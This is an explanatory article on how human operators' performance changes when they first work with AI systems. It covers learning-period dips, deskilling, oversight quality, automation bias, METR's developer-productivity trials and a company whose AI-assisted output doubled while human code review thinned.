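# Human operator performance when first working alongside new AI systems

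## What changes when people start working with a new AI system

When an organisation adopts an AI system, the work of the people around it usually changes. A radiologist who used to read each scan alone now sees a suggested finding beside the image. A programmer reviews code that a model wrote, and a child-protection worker takes a call with a risk score on the screen. All of them are operators, people who use an AI system in their work or supervise it. Over the next weeks and months, they learn where the system helps, adjust their routines, and come to trust it more or less than they did at first. Their results can rise, fall or drift during this period.

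When results fall after a new AI system is introduced, the staff may be in a learning period, the weeks or months in which operators are still adapting. The fall may then be an early dip that reverses once they have adapted. This pattern is familiar in factories, where economists call a drop in productivity followed by a climb the J-curve. But something may instead be wrong with the software or the way people use it, and the damage will build up if they simply wait. The two situations look much the same in the first month. People waiting for a recovery cannot yet know whether it will come, and expecting one can keep them from looking for a fault. A fault that goes unnoticed because everyone attributes it to the learning period, or because a good average hides it, is a masked error.

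Before operators start working with a system, an organisation can estimate how often it is wrong by running a silent trial. The system runs on live cases, but the people making the decisions do not see its output, so the organisation can compare its answers with theirs. A silent trial does not show what operators will do with the answers once they see them. Learning that requires comparing operators with different histories of using the system.

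### Four effects and how they add up

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define four such comparisons. They consider settings in which a tool makes recommendations and the same person repeatedly makes the final decision, as a doctor does with patients. Each comparison is between people at the same point in time who differ only in how long they have had the tool.

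In an invented example, a company introduces an AI tool to help staff catch problems in its paperwork. In month three, staff who have never had the tool catch 82 of every 100 problems, and those who have had it since the start catch 86. Staff using it for the first time that month catch 76, and those who have just lost it after using it until then catch 77.

| Effect | Comparison at month three | Result |
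|---|---|---|
| Total effect | had the tool all along, minus never had it | 86 − 82 = +4 |
| Immediate effect | using it for the first time, minus never had it | 76 − 82 = −6 |
| Habituation effect | had it all along, minus using it for the first time | 86 − 76 = +10 |
| Skilling effect | just lost it after using it all along, minus never had it | 77 − 82 = −5 |

Wang and Baiocchi call the total effect the "global" effect. It always equals the immediate effect plus the habituation effect (here −6 + 10 = +4), because the first-time users' results are added in one and subtracted in the other.

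A company that measured only the total effect would see a gain of four problems in a hundred, but the other three figures are a little worrying. For as long as the company hires, each new employee who starts on the tool will at first catch about six fewer problems in a hundred than a colleague without it. If the tool goes down for a day, its most experienced users will catch five fewer than people who never used it. A negative skilling effect like this is called deskilling. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), a randomised experiment, found that people who had solved problems with AI help did worse than the control group once the help was gone. Researchers have also looked for deskilling in colonoscopy.

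Most of the practical information is in the signs of the immediate and habituation effects. A negative immediate effect with a positive habituation effect indicates a learning period, in which the tool worsens newcomers' performance but practice improves it. The total effect may still be negative if practice has not yet made up for the initial harm. Wang and Baiocchi suggest either giving people realistic practice before they use the tool on actual cases or designing an interface that takes less learning.

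If the signs are reversed, the tool helps on first use and helps less as people get used to it. This may be because operators have stopped checking and accept whatever it recommends, or because they have grown tired of it and ignore it even when it is right. The four numbers are not enough to distinguish these explanations, so Wang and Baiocchi also recommend interviewing operators. If both effects are negative, the tool does harm at once and more harm with use, so waiting is the worst thing to do.

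A manager with a bad first month would most like to know the habituation effect, but on the first day it is zero by definition because nobody has any earlier exposure to the system. The total effect is then the same as the immediate effect, so calling the fall in performance a learning period at that stage is a forecast.

### Why most trials cannot see the learning period

Researchers have seldom measured these changes. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithm-assisted decisions, from papers published between January 2023 and June 2026. Every trial had at least some operators who used the tool more than once, yet only 51 (18.6%) examined whether the effect changed with repeated use or lingered after the tool was gone. The count is approximate because an AI research assistant did the searching, screening and first data extraction, though one of the two authors then checked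 the extraction by hand and corrected 36 entries on this point. Even allowing for a generous margin of error, a large majority of the trials did not examine either question.

The trials were also short. The median operator made 28 decisions, roughly one working day of use for the Thai radiologists interviewed in *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong, 2026), who read about 31 chest X-rays a day. In *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, de Jong (2026) likewise complains that most studies of AI-assisted decisions last a single session, so they cannot show whether an effect persists.

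A subtler problem affects the 52 trials that randomised single decisions. In these trials, the same person decided some cases with the tool's output and others without it, but operators carry their experience from case to case. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, illustrate this with a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge deciding whether to release people before trial saw a risk score only in even-numbered cases. Someone who gets a score in half of all cases may ignore it to stay consistent, or may learn patterns from the scored cases and apply them to the unscored ones. Either way, the trial does not show how the judge would act with a score in every case, which the county would want to know before adopting it. The team that ran the trial tested for spillover between cases and found none, but acknowledged that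 the test may have been too weak to detect it.

Wang and Baiocchi work out how large the distortion can get under simple models of human behaviour. In one model, operators become more inclined to agree with the tool the more they have used it, whether or not it is right. If the tool appears on a share *p* of decisions, gives the right answer with probability *μ*, and full exposure raises the chance of agreement by *β*, then a long trial misses the true total effect by

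−(1 − *p*) × (2*μ* − 1) × *β*.

If a tool is right 80% of the time and appears on half the decisions, and *β* is 0.2, the error is −0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2, or −0.06. The trial therefore understates the tool's benefit by six percentage points, because its operators are only half habituated. In a second model, where operators learn to follow the tool when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, the same trial understates the benefit by ten points. If operators instead lose patience each time they see the tool err, the trial overstates the benefit by about one point with these numbers. Real behaviour will be messier than any of the three models. The direction of the error depends on which habit operators are forming, and a per-decision trial cannot show which habit that is.

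Their alternative randomly assigns each person to a schedule. Some operators have the tool throughout and some never get it. Others start without it and receive it on staggered dates, while a last group starts with it and loses it on staggered dates. On any given date, the trial therefore includes long-term users, people who have never used the tool, people on their first day with it and people on their first day without it, so all four effects can be calculated by subtraction. Wang and Baiocchi call this a stepped double wedge, after the two staircases the schedules form when drawn as a grid.

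The double wedge needs many operators. In their simulations of the growing-agreement model, it estimated the total effect more accurately than the per-decision trial only above about 175 operators when past exposure mattered a lot, and only above about 3,700 when it mattered little. The median trial in their review had 89. The per-decision trial is still a poor substitute because, at any size, it gives no straightforward estimate of the other three effects. If operators on different schedules share an office and discuss the tool, the trial may have to assign whole sites to schedules. An organisation with a few dozen staff is too small for the full design, but it can introduce the tool in waves with randomly assigned start dates. Until the last wave starts, this gives rough estimates of the total, immediate and habituation effects, but not of the skilling effect, which requires taking the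 tool away from some operators.

### Oversight quality

An operator's overall score can rise while their oversight quality falls, or the reverse. Oversight quality is the share of the system's errors that the responsible humans notice and correct.

Suppose a tool handles 100 cases and gets 10 wrong. If a reviewer catches 9 of the errors, oversight quality is 90% and one error reaches the customer. Now suppose the tool doubles the team's output to 200 cases at the same error rate, but oversight quality falls to 60%. The reviewer catches 12 of the 20 errors, and 8 reach the customer. Correctly finished cases rise from 99 to 192, while the share of finished work that is correct falls from 99% to 96%, a loss that a busy manager can easily blame on the learning period. Yet eight times as many errors now reach customers. This is an ordinary example of a masked error, because the high average hides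 the increase.

Counting how often reviewers overrule the system is not enough to measure oversight quality, because some overrides are mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode the AI's advice in 30.5% of trials, rejecting correct advice in 20.8% of trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. A reviewer with that record looks vigilant, but their overrides do more harm than good on average. To measure oversight quality, an organisation has to know which of the system's outputs were wrong, for instance by having a second person check a random sample or by planting known errors.

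The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in an annotation task. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work, and when they had a more favourable view of AI. A team whose output has just doubled has less time per case for that extra work.

### Following too much, following too little

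Automation bias means following a system's output, or its silence, despite available evidence that it is wrong. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) distinguish errors of commission, where the operator acts on a wrong recommendation, from errors of omission, where the operator does nothing because no alert came. An operator who follows bad advice with no means of checking it does not show automation bias. Kahn and colleagues, who had participants identify aircraft with the help of an adviser, therefore counted automation bias only in the easier rounds, where anyone could have checked the answer against a printed guide.

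The opposite error is algorithm aversion, in which people ignore a system's output after seeing it make a mistake, even when it is the better guide. Dietvorst and colleagues documented this in 2015. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) cites their finding alongside later work by Logg and colleagues, who identified conditions under which people prefer an algorithm's judgement to a human's. Rejecting correct output can be as deadly as accepting incorrect output. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

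Calibrated reliance means following the system where it tends to be right and overriding it where it tends to be wrong. An operator who distrusts all of the system's advice can appear calibrated on a test that contains only bad advice. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed a study in which 244 people judged art with an AI adviser that misled them on 5 of 24 items. The people who did best on those five items tended to do worse on the other nineteen, where the advice was correct, because they resisted the AI in general.

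Kahn and colleagues offer a hint of what better calibration might look like. They compared 236 cadets at the West Point military academy with a public sample of 702 young people of similar education from nine countries. Cadets changed their answer nearly twice as often when the adviser had "undergone extensive testing" as when it was still in testing (8.5% against 4.6%), while the public sample hardly distinguished the two (11.7% against 11.4%). Kahn and colleagues cautiously credit the cadets' training, but the cadets' greater skill at the task seems at least as likely a reason. In the practice rounds, before any advice, they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public sample 52%. People who are good at a task need an adviser less and can judge one better, whether or not they have been taught about AI.

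### How people learn when a system is wrong

Whether operators learn anything about a new system's errors during a learning period depends heavily on the feedback they get. People can learn fast when feedback is quick and clear. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people watch a one-second animation of coloured dots, read an AI's answer about which colour was more numerous and its stated confidence, and say whether the AI was right. The two colours had equal numbers of dots, so the confidence figure was the only usable clue. After each of the 50 rounds, the screen showed participants whether they had judged correctly. When the AI exaggerated its confidence, participants learned to discount it, judging 55% of cases correctly in the first ten rounds and 87% in the last ten.

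Participants did less well when the experimenters reversed the signal, so that high confidence meant a probable error. Their accuracy rose from 42% to 69%, but 44% of them never really learned the pattern, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other conditions. Operators can apparently correct for a system whose errors they partly expect, but counterintuitive errors are much harder to learn, and even willing operators may not manage it.

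People may not learn how far to trust a new AI system if they never find out whether its answers were right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students answer reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with an assistant whose position the experimenters had fixed in advance. In the third of their four experiments, with 420 students, the assistant argued for the correct answer in either all or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer that the student was sure of. Among students who saw the right answer after each conversation, the assistant persuaded 67% if it had been right every time before and 21% if it had been wrong every time. Among students who saw no answers, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference small enough to be chance.

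In that experiment, the feedback group learned to trust a reliable assistant, which led two-thirds of them to abandon a correct answer when the assistant was wrong. Automation bias is thus a rational result of experience with a good system. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the clearest case among professionals, a study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish its credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the very experienced. The AI was a simulation, and its errors were far more frequent than a hospital would knowingly accept, so the size of the fall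 does not carry over to a clinic, but the same order of events might occur there. A system that performs well in its first weeks, when everyone is watching it, may leave its operators less prepared for its first serious mistake.

Surveys of trust will probably not give much warning either. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalyses an experiment in which 240 people made 7,200 decisions with an AI's help. After each decision, they saw whether the AI had been right and stated how accurate they expected it to be. In 67.3% of cases the stated figure did not change. When it did, it changed by about as much as the evidence warranted. Some people may have been rounding their answers or tired of adjusting a slider, and Biswas and colleagues note that their data cannot separate this from a real failure to learn. An organisation that sends its staff a monthly questionnaire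 would face much the same problem in either case.

It is hardest to tell a learning dip from a fault when a system that people have already learned gets worse. In one of the five studies that Liu reanalysed, people chose chess moves with an AI adviser over thirty rounds, and for one group the adviser's reliability dropped from 80% to 20% after round 20. The share of good moves fell from 0.70 to 0.21 over the next five rounds, then rose to 0.33 over the last five, and might have kept rising had the study continued. People's first choices, made before they saw any advice, showed no comparable change. Without knowing the cause, an observer would see a sharp drop and the beginning of a recovery, as in an early learning dip. But performance recovered because people learned to distrust a faulty adviser. An organisation that took the upturn as a sign that a learning period was running its course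 would have left the fault in place.

Most of the evidence on longer use is users' own accounts. Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong interviewed eleven radiologists who had each worked with a chest X-ray system for four years. The radiologists said they had adjusted their trust in it through repeated use. "We've learned what it often gets wrong and check those again," one said. Another thought that newly graduated doctors were more likely to accept the output without question. These accounts convincingly describe calibrated reliance, but the researchers did not measure whether the radiologists were right about their own habits.

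### Other reasons for a change over time

Most organisations have none of these trial designs and compare results before and after. Several things besides the operators' adaptation can affect such a comparison. Suppose that in month one at the invented company, staff without the tool caught 80 problems in 100 and first-time users caught 70. By month three, the long-term users catch 86. In a before-and-after comparison, the tool appears to add six points (86 against 80). But the staff who never had it also improved, from 80 to 82, because they had two more months in the job, so the tool accounts for only four of the six points.

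The cases may also have become harder or easier for unrelated reasons, or outside pressure, such as a shortage of hospital beds, may push decisions one way. The month-one figures can help reveal such influences. The total effect rose by 14, from −10 in month one to +4 in month three. Habituation accounts for 10 of that. The other 4 come from the immediate effect, which shrank from −10 to −6. Practice with the tool cannot explain that change, because first-time users have had none, so something else must have improved.

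A change in operators' performance may come from a change in the software. Wang and Baiocchi assume a tool that stays fixed for the whole trial, and they note that large language models break this assumption because they can change their output as they accumulate context about a user. Vendors also release updates. If a new version arrives in month two, a before-and-after chart will show a recovery that looks like human learning, and the organisation may conclude that its staff needed time when the first version was faulty. Keeping a dated record of every change to the system takes almost no effort and is often the only way to tell later whether the staff or the software improved.

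Early users are often volunteers, who differ from their colleagues in skill and enthusiasm. De Jong points to work by Riedl and Bogert, who followed chess players over time and found that how players chose to engage with AI feedback determined whether they improved or stagnated. Suppose the long-term users in the invented company had volunteered, and that before the tool arrived they caught 85 problems in 100 while everyone else caught 80. With the same two-point gain from experience, they would have reached 87 without the tool. They reached 86 with it, so the apparent gain of four points would be a loss of one.

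## Experienced programmers who were slower with AI and thought they were faster

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, ran a trial between February and June 2025 in which 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task, and they took 19% longer on the tasks where AI was allowed. They had expected AI to save them time, and after the trial they still believed it had.

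### How the trial worked

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited programmers who knew their work unusually well. All of them contributed regularly to open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. They had spent an average of five years on their project, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

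Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, mostly sized to take two hours or less. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI before the coin flip decided whether they could use it. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR trained the developers in the basics of Cursor and paid them $150 an hour.

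The flips produced 136 tasks with AI and 110 without. The AI tasks happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts, so simply dividing one average time by the other would have put the slowdown at 34%. To correct for this, the researchers fitted the equation

log *T* = *α* + *β* × *AI* + *δ* × log *F*,

where *T* is the time a task took, *F* is the developer's forecast of the time it would take without AI, and *AI* is 1 if the flip allowed AI and 0 if it did not. The coefficient *β* is then the difference in log time between two tasks with the same forecast, one with AI and one without. Converting it to a percentage with e^*β* − 1 gives the slowdown of 19%, with a 95% confidence interval from +2% to +39%. The data therefore fit a trivial slowdown about as well as a very large one.

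Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had saved them 20%. So on a task that would have taken 100 minutes unaided, a typical developer spent 119 minutes with AI and believed the task would have taken about 150 without it. Outside experts' forecasts were further off. The 34 economists METR asked predicted a saving of 39%, and the 54 machine-learning specialists predicted 38%.

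Screen recordings show that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers, checking them and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's code suggestions. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before throwing the result away and doing it by hand.

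Nobody counted how many of the AI's errors the developers missed, but indirect evidence suggests they checked its work well. Three-quarters of them said they read every line the AI wrote, and the code they submitted seemed about as good with AI as without. After a colleague's review, they spent another 15 minutes on AI tasks and 9 minutes on the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Checking the AI's work was also part of what slowed them down.

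### Whether it was a learning period

Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI tools, thought the developers were still learning to work with AI during the trial. More than half (56%) had never used Cursor before. Three-quarters slowed down and a quarter sped up, and one of those who gained most had the most Cursor experience. On this view, fitting AI into an established way of working slows developers down at first, and the trial ended before they saw the benefit.

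Nate Rush, one of the trial's authors, replied that inexperience with the tools could not explain why this trial came out differently, because earlier studies had found speedups among developers with similar or less experience. More than 90% of the developers already had reasonable experience of prompting, which outside reviewers had considered the main skill before anyone saw the results. Cursor is a close copy of VSCode, an editor most of them knew. The expert forecasters had known how experienced the developers were and had still expected large time savings. But Rush accepted that people might acquire some skills only after hundreds of hours, which the trial could not have detected.

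Rush's point about earlier studies is weaker than it looks, because several of them used small, self-contained exercises, such as writing a very basic web server. A beginner can gain from AI on such work at once, but learning to use it on a million lines of old code may take much longer.

The trial's data contain no clear sign of learning. Developers who had used Cursor before slowed down about as much as those who had not. When Becker and colleagues left out each developer's earliest AI tasks, up to the first eight, the slowdown barely changed. It also did not shrink over the first 30 to 50 hours of using Cursor.

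These checks make it fairly unlikely that the slowdown was a short dip that a few days' practice would fix. But they cover very little time. The average developer did eight or nine AI tasks of about two hours each, so the trial itself gave them less than 20 hours of practice. Even 50 hours is little more than a week of full-time work, and organisations that ask for patience with a new system usually mean months.

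The one developer with more than 50 hours of experience was faster with AI, which Willison took as support for his view. But that developer may have been quicker with such tools from the start, and Becker and colleagues warn that they have too little data to conclude much from one person. They also raise the possibility that people who rely on AI for long enough get worse at working without it.

Suppose a developer needs 60 minutes for a task unaided and 70 with AI, a slowdown of 17%. After months with the tool, the same task still takes 70 minutes with AI but now takes 75 without it. The developer appears to be 7% faster with AI, but only because their unaided work has slowed. This deskilling could be mistaken for the end of a learning period, because a trial that compares each person's aided tasks with their own unaided ones cannot distinguish the two. Rush made the same point to Willison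 and added that it is hard to say what the right baseline would be.

Willison agreed with Rush that no single factor was likely to explain the result, but his preferred explanation was the developers' deep knowledge of their own projects. The trial offers moderate support for this, because developers slowed down more on the kinds of task they rated themselves expert in. They also complained that the AI lacked their unwritten knowledge, such as which odd-looking line had to stay because old data depended on it.

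If that was the main cause, more hours with Cursor would not have removed it, because the developers would still have known the code better than the AI did. They would have needed to get a better tool or learn not to use AI for familiar work. They could have worked without AI from the first day, since the rules never required it. Anyone who noticed that AI was slowing them down could have stopped using it, which is why Becker and colleagues list over-optimism among the five likely causes of the slowdown.

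### Why the developers' own reports could not settle it

The developers were generally decent judges of time. The 19% slowdown is based on hours they logged themselves, and screen recordings support those logs. On the tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 25% by the recordings and 24% by the logs. Their forecasts also predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual time, both with AI and without.

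The developers misjudged how working with AI compared with working by hand. A developer who fixes a bug with AI knows how long it took but never finds out how long it would have taken by hand, so any estimate of the time saved is a guess. Impressions of effort may well influence that guess. One developer said that work with AI "felt like less effort", though another noticed no difference. In an interview with Davison, in *Does AI really make coding faster?*, Rush said that the study does not fully explain the gap between perceived and actual speed.

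Whatever its cause, the gap between perceived and measured speed makes operators' reports useless for deciding whether an early dip has ended. Reports can show that a dip is over only if they are worse during it than afterward. These developers expected AI to save them about a quarter of their time, and when they finished they estimated that it had saved a fifth, but they had actually taken about a fifth longer. They would probably have given much the same answers if the slowdown had ended halfway through.

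After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, but this was no better a guide to whether it sped them up than their own estimates. They may have valued its ease enough to accept taking longer, or they may have believed it was faster.

### The second trial

A repeat of the trial might have given a different result, even with the same tools. A 2026 reanalysis, *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, treats the trial as one of many that researchers could have run with other people and projects. It uses collections of medical and economic trials to estimate how much results usually vary between studies of the same question. Depending on the assumptions, the probability that AI slowed developers down on average across such settings is between 66% and 79%. That is some evidence of a general slowdown, but a weak basis for predicting the effect at any particular company.

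METR started a second trial in August 2025, using the newer tools then available. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, some from smaller and younger projects. Together they contributed more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval −38% to +9%) and the new recruits took 4% less (interval −15% to +9%), though both intervals include zero.

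The returning developers were 19% slower with AI at first and 18% faster later, but this does not establish that they had got through a learning period, because the tools had also changed. During 2025 many open-source developers took up agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which carry out a whole task with little supervision, and better software would have helped a complete beginner too. Only ten of the original sixteen returned, and they may have been the ones who got on best with AI. Comparing them with beginners on the newer tools would help separate the effect of experience from that of better software, but the new recruits cannot provide that comparison, since many of them were presumably using AI already. Because everyone moved on to different tools, we cannot know whether the original sixteen would eventually have overcome the slowdown with the tools of early 2025.

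In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) described the new figures as an unreliable signal, mainly because more and more developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them by hand. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. Another compared going back to unaided work to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

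Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour by hand. AI halves the time on four of them and makes no difference to the other six, so it saves two hours in ten, or 20%. If the developer submits only those six, the researchers will find no saving.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis by the blogger TFD (2026), suggests that something like this happened. AI saved about 6% of the time across all submitted tasks but 12% on those that developers had expected it to shorten substantially. If the tasks they withheld were more extreme cases of the same kind, the true saving was larger than the trial found. This also means developers had some idea of where AI would help them most, even if they estimated the size of the saving poorly.

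METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. One developer finished none of the tasks that the coin flip assigned to unaided work. Others ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR judged that its figures were probably a lower bound on the speedup, and that AI was likely speeding developers up more in early 2026 than it had a year before. It called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

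### The disappearing comparison group

Measuring the total effect defined in the previous section requires people who have never had the system. They are easy to find early in a rollout, but the effect gets harder to measure as the tool becomes more important to its users. Once most of a profession uses AI, the few who have never used it are unusual, and those who use it all day do not want to stop, especially for the work where it helps them most.

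Persuading them to stop would solve only part of the problem, because any deskilling would make the AI look more helpful than it is. Withheld tasks cause the opposite error, and the second trial may have had both errors.

METR considered several ways round this. It could pay more and run shorter, more intense experiments, so that fewer people refuse. It could assign each developer to work either with or without AI throughout, which would stop them holding back individual tasks but keep even more of the keenest users away. Or it could give everyone the same fixed task. None of these recovers the comparison an organisation could easily have made in its first weeks, when staff were still used to working without the system and would have been little inconvenienced if a coin flip had decided when they used it. An organisation that waits to see whether a dip in performance will pass before it starts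 measuring may no longer have anyone to compare with.

### What METR has measured since

As METR lost its comparison group, it turned partly to surveys. For *Measuring the Self-Reported Impact of Early-2026 AI on Technical Worker Productivity*, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and founders, between February and April 2026. The median respondent said that AI had made them three times as fast. The median estimate of how much more valuable their work had become was lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

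METR prefers the question about value because even accurate reports of speed can mislead. A researcher may use AI to build an interactive dashboard in a fraction of the time it would take by hand, but the dashboard may matter so little that they would never have built it without AI. Counting all the hours saved on such work overstates the benefit.

The survey also asked people to look back to March 2025, and the median respondent put the gain in value for that month at 1.3 times. METR's first group of developers did much of its work in the same month and lost time. Both findings could be right, because the respondents were different people and value is not the same as speed. But the survey answers can't show whether the respondents were slowed down too.

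METR had reasons to doubt the larger claims. It examined seven people who reported gains of ten times or more on at least two questions, and concluded that the two whose public work it could check were both overstating their gains. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. They knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, and may have corrected for it or overcorrected. METR leans weakly towards thinking they corrected rather than overcorrected.

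Other approaches avoid asking people to compare. METR's *Notes* describe Amy Deng's analysis of 5,305 transcripts of METR staff working with Claude Code, but she sought only an upper bound on the productivity gain. In July, METR (2026) still considered a comparison of researchers with and without AI ideal but very difficult to run accurately.

METR then studied a whole company, Anthropic, over 11 weeks from August to October 2026, using internal data, staff surveys and interviews with about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, and that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimate of the speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. Outsiders cannot check much of it because, according to METR's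 *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that the researchers had found most informative. The study also compared Anthropic with its own past, so other changes over that time could explain part of the acceleration, although METR was confident that it could rule out faster growth in the computing power used for training.

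The newest experiment has no group working without AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, every participant spent eight hours making the same program run faster. They were randomly assigned to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Nobody could withhold a task, since there was only one, and nobody had to give up AI. However, the experiment only compares the usefulness of the two models, so it can't show how either group would have done without AI. Eight hours is also too short to show whether people get better with a model as they get used to it.

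## A software company that doubled its output while human review thinned

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers a target of doubling their productivity within twelve months by using AI. The company would measure this by merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the tenth month after the email, output per developer had about doubled, and the share of pull requests that no human reviewed had risen from 11% to 32%.

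These records cover many months of regular use, so they are better evidence of how performance changes once people know the tools than METR's first trial, in which developers were slower with AI. The company was also unusually well suited to AI because it encouraged developers to experiment with the tools and put no limit on what they could spend on them. He and colleagues therefore treat its gains as an upper bound and expect smaller gains at a typical company.

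### How the comparison works

Developers chose when to start using AI, and those who started early were already much more productive than the rest, so comparing users with non-users would have overstated the tools' effect. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer with their own past, then removed the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Economists call this a difference-in-differences design. Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 after starting to use AI, while those coworkers go from 20 to 22. The developer's output is 1.5 times what it was and the coworkers' is 1.1 times, so the estimated effect is 1.5 / 1.1, or about 1.36 times.

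The more cautious version fits the equation

log *y* = *α* + *λ* + *β* × *Adopted*,

where *y* is the number of pull requests a developer opens in a month. Each developer has their own constant *α*, which absorbs lasting differences in skill or role. Each calendar month has its own constant *λ*, which absorbs anything that affected everyone, such as holidays or the email itself. *Adopted* is 1 in months when the logs show the developer using Cursor or Claude Code, and 0 otherwise. Using AI then multiplies output by e^*β*. Of the 564 developers with at least three active months, 451 used the tools at some point and 113 apparently never did.

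This estimate is causal only if the users' output would have followed the same trend as their colleagues' without AI. The users' output was flat in the months before they started, which supports the assumption. But some people may have begun splitting their work into smaller pieces to reach the target in the same month they started using AI. He and colleagues checked for this and found that pull requests had instead grown. The median rose from 35 lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. Developers were active on about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain. He and colleagues did not measure the value of the extra changes, so the additional code may not have been equally useful.

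### How output changed over time

Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI, with no early dip. It reached 1.51 times the earlier rate after three months, 1.55 after six and 1.99 after nine, so measuring only the first weeks would have missed most of the gain. The email itself had little visible effect. Output barely moved in June 2025 and rose as individual developers took up the tools.

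The 1.99 figure probably overstates the effect, because it makes only a crude allowance for company-wide changes. He and colleagues' main estimate, which gives each calendar month its own constant, is a gain of 1.46 times at the level of use reached in April 2026.

Two newer estimators put the average gain over all months of use at 14% and 18%, compared with 42% in the simplest model and 22% in the one with monthly constants. In the ordinary design, people who started early are part of the comparison group for people who started later. If the early starters are still improving, the calculation subtracts their improvement from the later starters' gain. The newer estimators compare each user only with developers who have not yet started. Neither of their estimates is statistically significant at the 5% level.

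He and colleagues argue that these estimators understate a gain that grows with use. Output rose steeply across the company in early 2026, including among people counted as not yet using AI, and the estimators count that rise as a general change over time rather than an effect of AI. Some of those people were using AI, since 36 of the 113 supposed non-users had opened at least one pull request that the company labelled as written by AI. Both points are reasonable, but the size of the effect remains very uncertain, and He and colleagues are more confident of its direction.

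It is also unclear from the data how much of the growth came from developers' learning and how much from better tools. Anthropic released three new Claude models between September 2025 and February 2026, while the developers were gaining practice. He and colleagues tried to separate the two effects by estimating a step in output at each release. They got −12%, −19% and +85%, which make little sense as the effects of successively better models. When they tested an invented release in August 2025, they found a drop as large as those at the real releases.

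Output rose by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but only by 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from zero. This fits METR's result, since the developers in that study worked on large, mature projects.

### Who starts and who continues

If most of the gain comes from sustained use, it matters who keeps using the tools. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) examined this at Microsoft in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*. In early 2026, tens of thousands of engineers there could try these agents, which developers instruct by typing in a terminal. To see who took up GitHub's Copilot CLI, one such agent, the researchers followed engineers who had no access to its rival, Claude Code.

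Colleagues' use was the best predictor of whether an engineer would try the tool. When more than a quarter of the people under the same manager's manager had used it in the previous two weeks, an engineer had about three times the odds of starting that week. The odds were 82% higher if the engineer's direct manager used it. Murphy-Hill and colleagues could not tell whether engineers copied their coworkers or similar people worked near each other. Junior engineers were slightly less likely to try the tool, and years at the company made little difference.

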